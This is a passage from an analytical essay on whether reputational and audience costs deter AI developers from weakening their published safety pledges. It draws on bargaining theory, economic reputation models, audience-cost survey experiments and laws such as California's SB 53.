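# Does Reputation Stop AI Developers from Weakening Their Pledges?

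## What AI developers promise and what keeps a promise in place

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish statements about their future conduct, including which uses of their products they forbid, what tests they will run before releasing a model, and when they would stop training one. A pledge is a public statement that a developer will or will not do something, and that no outside party can enforce as a contract. The developer can usually rewrite its pledge. Concern for its reputation may stop it from weakening the pledge if it expects to lose customers, staff, investors or political goodwill by doing so.

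### The main kinds of pledge

Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a product. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* lists its Prohibited Use Policy among the rules the company has written to prevent "potentially harmful outputs and misuse of our products". Such rules primarily bind customers, but they also work as pledges, because the developer is telling everyone else whom it will turn away.

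Ethical principles are shorter and broader. Google first published its AI Principles in 2018, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still describes them as principles that "guide our overall safety practices in AI". It would be hard to prove that anyone had broken a commitment that broad.

Safety frameworks are more exact. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines them as protocols that leading companies adopt to keep the risks of their most advanced models at an acceptable level, and counts twelve developers that had published one. Typically, a developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards once a model has it.

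Three of these frameworks matter most for the question of reputation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy models with a "High" level of dangerous capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Models that reach the higher "Critical" level also require safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets similar capability levels and describes a review process that the company expects will "prevent models posing unacceptable levels of risk from being deployed". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, contains two conditional promises to hold back. One applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic then "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument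 that catastrophic risk is contained. A promise of this kind is a pause commitment. Before February 2026, Anthropic's pause commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

Developers have also made voluntary commitments to governments. Seven companies promised at the White House in July 2023 to have their systems tested internally and externally before release, among other things. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Google DeepMind (2025) called the Seoul commitments "an important step" towards a collective effort.

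Much of this wording leaves developers room to do less without changing it. When Google DeepMind judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do, because its own release adds little danger if rivals offer similar abilities with few safeguards. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap, a companion document, as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and states that they are not hard commitments. Developers have less need to edit loose wording, so a count of edits will miss some cases where a developer weakens its pledge in practice.

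### Who may change the text

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework, which it still calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Only the Frontier Governance Framework appears below, because its amendment terms do not cover the Preparedness Framework.

| Document | Who decides on a change | Notice promised |
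|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 (Anthropic) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it; the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | New text public on or before the day it takes effect, with the differences in a changelog |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 (OpenAI) | Senior officers or the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, may propose it; the legal department runs the process; material updates go to a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board for oversight | Changes and reasons for material updates public within 30 days |
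| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 (Google DeepMind) | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review the updated version | None in the section on updates, though the document lists past versions |

Nobody outside the three companies has a veto. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to watch over its public mission, comes closest. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers and for any risk report in which the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic's board only has to consult the Trust on amendments to the policy.

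The companies also differ in how they announce changes to their policies. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its policy's versions and supplies marked-up comparisons for several of them, including versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, the first three after the February 2026 rewrite. It explained the rewrite in a separate post. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework without a press release. A member of the research group GovAI noted in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that this was a first for the framework, and judged the update an improvement because it raised the security standard for models open to dangerous misuse. An unannounced change is a quiet revision only if it weakens the policy. The term also covers weakenings that a developer announces without naming what it removed.

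### Formal and informal entrenchment

Legal scholars use "entrenchment" for arrangements that make something hard to undo. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) start from a loose definition, that political change has become "more difficult than it otherwise would (or should) be". Formal entrenchment works through rules about changing the rules, such as the supermajorities required to amend the US Constitution. Informal entrenchment, which they call "functional", covers everything else that has the same effect.

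Their main example of the informal kind is Social Security, the American public pension. No special legal barrier protects it from repeal, but the program created a large group of people with a stake in it, and that group has fought off attempts to cut it. They report that President Roosevelt planned it that way so that no later politician could scrap it.

Formal rules do little to entrench AI pledges. Levinson and Sachs discuss one test under which an arrangement counts as entrenched only if it is harder to change than it was to create. A policy that management proposes and a board approves would probably fail this test, since the same process can change it.

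At least one person who helped devise safety frameworks was counting on informal pressure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a writer who developed the idea with METR in 2023, recalls that one aim was to push companies to build safeguards in time, and that this did not need ironclad commitments, only something like the thought that "it would be embarrassing to fall short of a standard". Employees who joined a company because of its pledge, or customers who chose it over a rival for that reason, might also defend the pledge, as pensioners defend Social Security. But a subscriber who cared about a safety promise has something much less tangible to lose than a monthly check, and most of the people whom the promise protects have no dealings with the company at all.

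Levinson and Sachs also caution that a law can last without being entrenched. Laws against murder have lasted for centuries because people still want them. A pledge may likewise stand for years because the developer has no wish to drop it. Conduct can also change while the text stays the same. Levinson and Sachs point out that most constitutional change in the United States has come through new interpretations of unchanged words. Developers can reinterpret their pledges too, and Anthropic assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to its Responsible Scaling Officer.

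### Weakening, breaking and failing to fulfil a pledge

A hypothetical developer, Corvane, has pledged that an outside laboratory will test every model before release. Corvane weakens the pledge if it changes "every model" to "models we consider high-risk". It breaks the pledge if it keeps the wording but releases an untested model. If Corvane has also promised to open a public testing center by December and doesn't, it has failed to fulfil a pledge, which differs from breaking one because Corvane did nothing it had promised not to do.

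In practice, a developer may admit missing a commitment and weaken it at the same time. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. The new version of the policy, published alongside the disclosure, allowed six months, on the grounds that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues, about the February 2026 rewrite, that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. If this is right, strong backlash against weakening a pledge could do some harm. A developer might leave the pledge on its website to avoid bad press and then break it, which outsiders would find harder to detect than an open revision.

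Audience cost is also different from reputational cost. An audience cost is the penalty people impose on a developer for breaking its word, beyond any penalty for what it now does. Suppose Corvane and an otherwise identical competitor both release models without outside testing, but only Corvane had promised to have its models tested. If Corvane loses eight percent of its customers over the release and the competitor loses five percent, the audience cost is the difference of three percentage points. Reputational cost is broader because it doesn't require a broken promise. If Corvane leaks its users' medical questions, it will lose business whether or not it ever made a promise about them.

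Customers who leave a developer over a military contract may object to military work itself, and would have left even if the developer had never promised to refuse it. In that case, the fear of losing them discourages the developer from taking the contract, but the pledge does not add to that deterrent.

### Who can punish a developer, and how

Customers can cancel or move to a competitor, which is easy for someone with a monthly subscription but slow for a business that has built its software around one supplier's model. Staff can resign, refuse particular work, organize, or talk to journalists. Investors can sell their shares, stay out of the next funding round, or vote against management if they have enough votes to matter. Governments can withhold contracts, open investigations, and pass laws, but they can also press a developer to drop a pledge. Experts can publish criticism, lower a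 company's score in a public rating, or decline to be named as its reviewers. Campaigners have little direct power over a developer and work mostly by getting these other groups to act.

None of them can react to a change they have not noticed. Anthropic has given two of these groups some help. It shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns, and lets outside reviewers publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential information. It also runs a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy, but this is of little use against an amendment that the board has properly approved.

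### What the law adds

In 2025, California became the first American state to pass a law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The act, known as SB 53 and available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as it stood in January 2026, such a developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

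Under these rules, a developer violates the statute if it acts against its published framework, but it can comply by first rewriting the framework and explaining why. The explanation can come up to a month after the change, too late for anyone to object beforehand. The act also does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so the developer is the first to judge whether it owes an explanation. The state attorney general enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue that brings a company under the rule.

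Whether the 30-day rule covers a pledge also depends on which document contains it. OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's SB 53, and Anthropic addresses the act in separate compliance documents. The rule therefore doesn't appear to cover the companies' better-known pledges, in the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy, at least where they go beyond the compliance documents. The ban on misleading statements is broader because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

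In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI designed its framework to meet this code as well. It promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to draw up a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the code. OpenAI describes the public text as a summary of its European safety and security framework, so outsiders who compare two public versions are comparing summaries.

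The US Federal Trade Commission has long used general law against deceptive business practices to bring cases against companies that broke promises in their own privacy policies. The same law could apply to an AI developer that breaks a safety pledge while still displaying it, provided the pledge mattered to the people buying the product. It offers much less protection when a company openly changes its pledge and then does what the new text permits.

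A developer that wants to escape a pledge thus has a legal reason to edit it first, and the main deterrent is the reaction it expects. This deterrent's effect is hard to observe because a company that drops a plan to weaken a pledge for fear of the response usually leaves no public trace. Any list of known cases therefore has a selection problem. An unchanged pledge may have survived because the developer feared a backlash or because it still agrees with the pledge. The evidence needed is on whether expected backlash changes what developers do, which is a narrower question than whether people get angry.

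## When theory says going back on a public promise is costly

Political scientists and economists have both asked why anyone would keep a promise that no court will enforce. Political scientists started with threats between governments, and economists started with ordinary trade. Both found conditions under which whoever breaks a promise loses more than they gain.

### Tying one's own hands

In "An Essay on Bargaining", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so has no reason to believe the buyer who insists on a limit of $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth, so the seller has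 to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Few people can arrange such a bet, but "the pledge of one's reputation" is a powerful substitute and sometimes the only one. Schelling described union leaders who expect management to offer $1.60 an hour. Before the talks, they persuade their members that any competent negotiator would get close to $2. They can then truthfully tell management that they would lose their positions if they settled for less.

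Corvane, the hypothetical developer, could use a pledge in the same way. If it has promised never to sell to armed forces and a defense ministry asks for its models, Corvane can refuse by saying that many of its engineers would resign if it agreed. The pledge helps Corvane refuse because dropping it would harm the company. A developer may therefore want its promises to be damaging to abandon, at least at the time it makes them.

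Schelling also examined how such commitments fail. They work only if outsiders can see both the original position and the final outcome. He thought people can commit to a principle more convincingly than to a number. A union has no obvious reason to stand firm at $2.07 an hour instead of $2.02, but it can stand firm on profit sharing. AI pledges contain both kinds of terms. A ban on military customers is a principle, while Anthropic's old three-month testing interval was a number, and the company gave a practical reason for changing it. Schelling advised anyone who has to give way to find such a reason, preferably "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment" that even the opponent would accept.

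Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, formally modeled a similar idea. Two governments confront each other in public, and at each moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, explains that the other side can learn about a leader's resolve from escalation only if, among other things, this cost can grow so large that war becomes preferable to a concession.

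In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) later distinguished two ways of making a commitment believable. Leaders tie their hands when they set themselves up to suffer a penalty only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset, for instance by mobilizing troops. An AI developer ties its hands by publishing a promise to test its models and sinks costs by building a testing laboratory. Building the laboratory shows that the developer was serious at the time, but the money is spent whether or not it goes on to test its models.

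Fearon's model takes the audience's anger as given. Slantchev notes that scholars have found it hard to explain why a sensible public would punish a leader for backing down, when that may by then be the wisest course. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost*, by Scott Ashworth and Kristopher Ramsay, offers one answer. Citizens do best if a leader who starts a crisis and retreats is less likely to keep office than one who never started it, because this discourages leaders from picking fights in bad circumstances. But when war would do relatively little harm, citizens should still reward a leader more for retreating than for fighting. By analogy, customers might reasonably treat a developer that drops a promise worse than one that never made it, to discourage empty promises, though this would also discourage some sincere ones.

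### Reputation as something to lose

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a firm whose customers cannot judge the quality of its product before they buy. No court enforces the firm's promises, and its managers "place no value on honesty per se". In each period the firm can deliver what it promised or charge the full price for a product that is cheaper to make. If it cheats, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying from it any goods whose quality they cannot judge beforehand.

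An honest firm earns a profit every period, while a firm that cheats earns a larger profit once. Profit here means what is left after subtracting all the costs the firm could recover by closing. At an interest rate of r per period, honesty is more profitable as long as the one-time profit from cheating is less than (1 + r)/r times the honest profit per period. If r is 10 percent a year, the multiple is 11, so the firm would turn down a one-time gain worth ten years of honest profit.

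In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm keeps its promise of quality only if breaking it would lose the firm future profit. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, the firm always cheats, even though all its customers will find out. Buyers who want quality must therefore pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". Competing firms then spend the premium on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as signs and advertising, and these work like collateral. A developer that sold access to its models at barely above cost would therefore lose little if customers left over a broken pledge. Computing capacity that it could rent to someone else would not work as collateral, because the developer could still recover its value after customers left.

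Klein and Leffler relax some of their assumptions in footnotes, and each change weakens the deterrent to cheating. Cheating is more profitable if new customers arrive who have not heard about it, or if old ones forget. If buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, the whole industry shares the loss from one firm's cheating. And if everyone knows when the firm will make its last sale, the deterrent fails entirely. The firm has no reason to be honest in the last period, so it has none in the period before, and so on back to the first. A milder version of this could happen at a developer whose leaders expected one company to win the race for advanced AI within two years, because they would put little weight on the customers they might lose after that.

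Pledges about safety or military use fit this model less well than pledges about the product. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will notice if its answers get worse, but can't tell from them whether the company ran its promised tests or sold the same model to an army. MacLeod reviewed research on contracts that leave much unspecified and concluded that how well repeat purchase works is "very sensitive to the characteristics of the good or service exchanged". Firms also generally lose little when they harm third parties, whom many AI pledges are meant to protect.

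*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) explains why a company might defend its reputation even when giving way once would cost it little. The paper starts from a story by the economist Reinhard Selten about a chain store that faces one possible competitor after another. The store loses money whenever it fights a newcomer. If everyone knows this, the store never fights, by the same backward reasoning as before. Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store benefits from fighting. A store that does not benefit then has a reason to fight anyway, because giving way once would reveal this and encourage every later competitor to enter.

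Even a slight doubt can deter competitors. In the worked example, they think there is a one in ten chance that the store benefits from fighting, and each would enter if it thought a fight was less than 50% likely. Every competitor stays out until only three are left to decide.

Outsiders are similarly unsure whether a developer keeps its promises on principle or only when convenient. A developer that keeps them only when convenient can still benefit from acting principled, as long as people's trust will be valuable on many future occasions. Once it has plainly weakened a pledge, it has less of a reputation to protect, so a second weakening should come more easily than the first. In Kreps and Wilson's model, competitors never change their minds about a firm that has given in once, but real audiences are probably more forgiving if the company has a decent excuse.

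### A condition for dropping a pledge

One rough condition captures much of this. A developer that cares only about money drops a pledge when

G > qL / (r + d)

G is the present value of the gain from dropping the pledge, and q is the chance that audiences notice. L is the yearly rate of loss at the start. The developer discounts future money at a yearly rate r, and the loss shrinks at a yearly rate d as anger fades.

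The right-hand side adds up the developer's losses over time. After t years the developer is losing money at a rate of L × e^(−dt) a year, and it discounts that loss by a factor of e^(−rt). The sum over all future years is L/(r + d). The right-hand side multiplies this sum by q because the change may go unnoticed.

Suppose Corvane would gain $200 million by dropping its pledge. There is a 90 percent chance that people notice, in which case it expects to lose business at a starting rate of $100 million a year. If it discounts future losses at 10 percent a year, its decision depends on how long people stay angry.

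| Fading rate (d) | Time for the loss to halve | Expected loss | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | $900 million | Holds |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | $300 million | Holds |
| 0.35 | 2 years | $200 million | Break-even |
| 1 | 8 months | $82 million | Falls |
| 2 | 4 months | $43 million | Falls |

The top row uses Klein and Leffler's assumption that nobody forgets. There, Corvane would keep its pledge unless the chance of anyone noticing the change fell below 20 percent. In the bottom row, Corvane would lose only $48 million even if the change were certain to be noticed, so making the change more visible would not lead it to keep the pledge.

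Strictly, d measures how fast business returns, which may have little to do with how people feel. A subscriber who angrily switches to a rival and gets used to it is still lost to the company after the anger fades. A subscriber who cancels for a month and then comes back costs the company almost nothing. An engineer who resigns will probably not return.

Corvane's decision also depends on its managers' own estimates of these figures. If they overestimate the threat of a boycott, it will still deter them, and if they have never seen one, they may leave it out of their calculations.

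Only part of L is an audience cost. If half of the $100 million comes from people who object to the new conduct itself, then with d at 0.2 the conduct alone would cost $150 million, and Corvane would go ahead. The broken promise raises the total to $300 million, so Corvane holds back. The pledge would make no difference if the gain were $100 million, because the cost of the conduct alone would deter Corvane, or if it were $400 million, because even the full cost would not.

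### What makes the cost small

A developer can limit the damage to its reputation from weakening a pledge by wording the pledge vaguely. If it promises "appropriate" safeguards, critics must first show that a change demands less, and most people will not follow the argument. Fewer people will notice the change, and those who do will be less sure that the developer broke its promise. Schelling made a similar point about negotiators who make a commitment so unclear that its audience "cannot exactly identify compliance". But a vague pledge is also worth less to begin with, both to the developer and to everyone else.

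Low visibility affects q directly. Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, argues that American presidents often keep foreign policy out of the public eye when the stakes are modest, giving up the credibility that a public stand would bring. A developer with a published pledge has already taken a public stand, so it can avoid attention only later, by revising the text quietly.

An excuse lowers L among people who have noticed the change. Customers who accept that the old rule was unworkable, or that circumstances have changed, may not feel that the developer broke a promise to them. Schelling would have expected the best excuses to keep the original principle but reinterpret what it requires.

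Rivals matter in two ways. When several developers weaken similar pledges, each can point to the others, and the change reveals less about any one of them. Rivals also determine whether angry customers have a good alternative. If every other developer has the same policy or a noticeably worse product, a customer gives up a lot by leaving and achieves little, so L shrinks even if customers stay just as angry. But a single competitor with an equally good model and an intact pledge could quickly make L large.

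Some audiences want the developer to drop its pledge. If dropping a limit on military work loses Corvane $100 million a year in subscriptions but brings in $70 million a year from companies that prefer to buy from a military supplier, the net loss starts at $30 million a year. A government that wants the limit removed can also punish the developer for keeping it. Avoiding that punishment counts as part of G in the condition.

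### Why strong deterrence leaves few traces

The condition also explains why researchers have had such trouble finding audience costs. Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, examined what it would take to show directly that leaders who escalate a crisis and then back down risk losing office. Researchers see the penalty only when a leader incurs it. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid it by standing firm or never making the threat, so the cases left to observe are mostly those where leaders expected a light one. For this reason, some scholars have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science, according to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018).

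Suppose twenty developers would each gain $200 million by weakening a pledge. Ten face an expected loss of $900 million from backlash, so they keep their pledges. The other ten face an expected loss of $43 million, so they weaken theirs. Backlash has deterred half the developers, but someone who studied only the ten weakenings would find a brief fuss and a small loss each time, and might conclude that backlash does not deter developers.

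Selection also happens earlier, when developers decide what to promise. A developer that fears being held to a strong promise can publish a weak one, so researchers can study only the pledges that developers thought were safe to make.

Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco, who wrote *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to get around this by modeling the anticipation. Their model implies how often countries should start disputes, back down, stand firm or escalate at a given level of audience costs, and they use the recorded outcomes to infer those costs. They had data on many countries over many years, but far too few AI developers have published safety frameworks for this kind of inference. Evidence about developers has to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents about a change a company considered and rejected, or a comparison of similar companies facing different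 audiences.

### Historians look for audience costs

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any in which audience costs played a significant part. Leaders seldom issue the clear, binding threats that the theory depends on. They prefer to keep their options open by warning of unspecified "grave consequences". If they later retreat, they can say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a token gesture fulfilled the threat.

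Snyder and Borghard's second argument, which is more damaging for pledges, is that the public cares much more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader's deeds match earlier words. They found no case in which a public that opposed confrontation punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs appeared only as a secondary influence, and only where the public had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. If customers judge AI developers the same way, the pledge itself adds little to L.

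They add that the public cares about national honor whether or not anyone has made an explicit threat, and that authoritarian opponents don't interpret democratic politics the way the theory assumes. The second point has no obvious counterpart for pledges, because a developer's audiences can act even if no foreign government believes they will.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a set of great-power crises. According to Slantchev's summary, he argued that democratic leaders avoid statements that would bind them, that opponents ignore such statements anyway, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev replies that the first two claims conflict, because leaders would not try so hard to avoid public commitments that bound nobody. He also points to evidence in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German minister Kiderlen stirred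 up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered serious political damage when it backed down.

Slantchev's point about avoidance is persuasive, but Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid bluffs because bluffing is bad policy, with or without an audience. Similarly, a developer may word its AI safety framework carefully because it fears being held to a firm promise, or because it does not know what the next model will require.

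Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that historical case studies could settle the matter, because researchers would have to trace an event that did not happen. A leader who planned to inflame public opinion to bind himself would have good reason not to write the plan down, since it works less well if the public learns of it. Missing documents are therefore weak evidence that no such plan existed. Gartzke and Lupu are also unsure about the theory, because it needs a public that follows events closely, and most people know little about foreign policy. Even fewer people are likely to follow amendments to AI safety frameworks.

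In *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, Ahmer Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu use a model to show that even limited audience costs can change the outcome of a crisis, partly by strengthening a leader's bargaining position. Similarly, a small penalty won't stop a developer from weakening a pledge when the gain from doing so is huge, but it can when the decision is close. So even if Snyder and Borghard are right that audience costs are usually minor, they may still sometimes matter.

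### From leaders to AI companies

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied this literature to AI in its brief *Decoding Intentions*. The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial harm "if they back down or fail to make good" on a promise or threat. It adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two mechanisms, tying hands and sunk costs. A developer can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, and it can sink costs by investing heavily in testing facilities. Installment costs come later, such as the cost of continuing checks on how data centers use their chips. Reducible costs come at the start but can be offset over time, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

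A pledge that the developer can rewrite belongs mostly to the first group, so it is only as strong as the audience's reaction. The other groups can support it. For example, a developer that pays outside inspectors every month gives people something to notice if the payments stop, which raises q. CSET discusses private companies' release of language models in one of its three case studies and warns that commercial actors may think about the costs differently from governments.

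The comparison with an elected leader fails in several ways. Voters decide together, on a known date, whether a leader stays, and a few percent of them can end a career. Customers leave a company one at a time, and losing a few percent of them makes for a poor quarter. Ashworth and Ramsay set out why citizens would punish a retreat to improve future conduct, but this reasoning gives an individual customer little motive to act, because a customer has little reason to think that one cancellation will change the company's behavior. A leader also faces an opposition party that gains from publicizing every retreat, whereas a company's rivals may have made the same retreat themselves.

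The timing differs too. In the public confrontations Fearon describes, backing down does more damage as each side escalates. A pledge can sit on a website for years without anyone mentioning it. Breaking it may become more damaging if the company keeps citing it to recruit staff or win contracts, and less damaging as the people who joined because of it leave.

But a company faces some pressures that a leader doesn't. Customers can leave at any time, and skilled staff can take their knowledge to a competitor. A developer also needs buyers, regulators and recruits to believe it repeatedly. Kreps and Wilson found that in this setting, even a slight doubt about a firm's character makes its reputation worth defending. Klein and Leffler's model of a firm therefore fits a developer's relationship with its customers better than Fearon's model of a leader does, though it fits poorly where buyers cannot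 observe whether the company keeps its word. Employees are closer than customers to the informed audience that Fearon's theory requires.

None of these models can show how much of L comes from the broken promise itself. Scholars of international crises have measured this with survey experiments that compare reactions to a leader who retreats from a threat with reactions to one who never made a threat. Researchers could make the same comparison for a company and its pledge.

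## Experiments on how people judge a broken promise

In a survey experiment, respondents read different versions of a short invented story, called a vignette. The researcher assigns the versions at random and controls whether the leader in each one breaks a promise. This prevents leaders who fear a backlash from dropping out of the data by keeping their word. Tomz (2007) used this method in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* to produce the first direct evidence of audience costs.

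In Tomz's vignette, one country invades its neighbor. Some respondents read that the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to send troops but sent none when the invasion continued. The president who made the empty threat did 16 percentage points worse, and the penalty was larger the further the president had escalated before backing down. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% cited the president saying one thing and doing another.

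The United States stays out of the war in both versions, so respondents cannot be reacting to a difference in the final policy.

Nearly 60% of the experiments on international relations in leading journals used American subjects, so their results may not apply to other publics. Researchers later reran the audience cost experiment and three other well-known ones, with identical wording, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The effects were broadly stable across countries, although one of the four experiments failed to replicate in one setting.

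### Promising to act and promising not to act

Tomz studied a threat to do something, whereas many AI pledges are promises not to do something, such as sell to armed forces. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both. In summer 2014 they recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each one of six versions of the invasion story.

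| President's first statement | What the president did | Reason given | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | None needed | 51% |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | New information | 51% |
| "We will send troops if the attack continues" | Sent troops | None needed | 53% |
| "We will send troops if the attack continues" | Stayed out | None | 29% |
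| "We will send troops if the attack continues" | Stayed out | New information | 65% |

The statements are paraphrases. Among presidents who sent troops without giving a reason, the one who had promised to stay out scored 12 points lower than the one who had threatened to go in. Among those who stayed out, the one who had threatened to go in scored 22 points lower than the one who had promised to stay out.

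Levy and colleagues had not predicted this difference and offer two tentative explanations. First, respondents were 8 points more likely to assume the president had learned something new when he broke a promise to stay out than when he failed to carry out a threat. Second, the promise to stay out had no stated conditions, whereas the threat named the event that would trigger it, so readers may have assumed the promise applied only "at this time".

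If the second explanation is right, the wording of a pledge matters a good deal. A pause commitment that names a dangerous capability and the company's response to it resembles the threat, so abandoning it should do more damage to the company's reputation. A general statement that a company does not work with armies resembles the promise to stay out. People can easily read it as a description of current policy, even if the company meant it as a commitment.

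The 12-point penalty is also less well supported than the 22-point one. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a replication from July and August 2021. It again found a penalty for empty threats, but respondents were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who acted consistently. The paper suggests that people may punish inconsistency only in some periods or contexts. The closest experimental evidence on a developer that drops a "we will not" pledge is therefore a moderate penalty that a replication did not find.

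Levy and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked whether other countries would believe the president's future threats and promises. Both kinds of broken commitment raised the share of respondents who thought this unlikely by more than 30 percentage points. Breaking a promise to stay out raised the share who called the president incompetent by only 8 points and hardly changed views of America's general reputation.

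A developer could likewise keep most of its customers' goodwill after weakening a pledge but find that few people believe its next one. That loss of credibility would matter much more if the company was about to ask a government to trust its own safety tests than if it had no more promises to make.

### Inconsistency, policy and competence

Tomz's comparison combines two possible complaints. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) distinguish people who punish a leader for going back on a threat from those who punish the leader for threatening force at all. They call the second penalty a belligerence cost. Someone who hates war may be relieved when a president backs down, but still rate the president lower for having made a reckless threat. Kertzer and Brutger therefore argue that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people dislike inconsistency.

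In *Trade Rage*, an experiment on trade disputes with countries such as China and Canada, the president either left tariffs alone, threatened to raise them and backed down, or threatened to raise them and followed through. Americans penalized the president for making the threat but generally supported backing down. This fits Snyder and Borghard's view that the public cares more about policy than about consistency.

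The belligerence cost has only a rough equivalent for an AI company. Few people would resent Corvane for promising to test its models, though some would resent a promise to refuse military work. People who disliked the promise from the start will probably welcome its end, as Americans welcomed the end of the tariff threat. A survey that averaged their answers with those of the promise's supporters could find almost no effect even if the supporters were furious.

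Nomikos (2019) goes further in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*. He and Nicholas Sambanis argue that respondents mostly judge whether a leader is competent, meaning able to get the result they wanted or expected. When a vignette doesn't explain why the president stayed out or backed down, respondents supply their own reason. In their experiment, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. They also told some respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When success looked likely, respondents thought less of a president who had stayed out from the start, so the extra penalty for backing down shrank.

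Another of their tests measured how Americans react when foreign leaders make empty threats. If Americans punish empty threats because they damage America's honor, they should not care when another country's leader makes one, but they disapproved of those leaders too. Nomikos concludes that respondents generally dislike politicians who behave inconsistently. This counts against Fearon's theory, in which the leader puts the nation's honor at stake. It is more encouraging for the hope that reputation will hold AI pledges in place, because a chatbot's users have no national honor invested in its maker's usage policy but could still dislike inconsistency.

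Once a leader has made a promise, the remaining choice is between keeping it and breaking it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, observed that Tomz had not weighed the penalty for backing down against the political cost of going to war. Their two survey experiments, on representative samples, measured approval under every outcome, including war.

The table above allows a similar calculation for promises to stay out. A president who kept the promise had 51% approval and one who broke it without explanation had 41%, so breaking it lowered approval by 10 points. With new information as the reason, both had 51%, so breaking the promise did not lower approval. A developer would have to make the same comparison. If keeping a pledge means releasing a noticeably worse product than its rivals, customers may punish the developer for that as well, and the audience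 cost alone will overstate its reason to keep the pledge.

### Good reasons and partial substitutes

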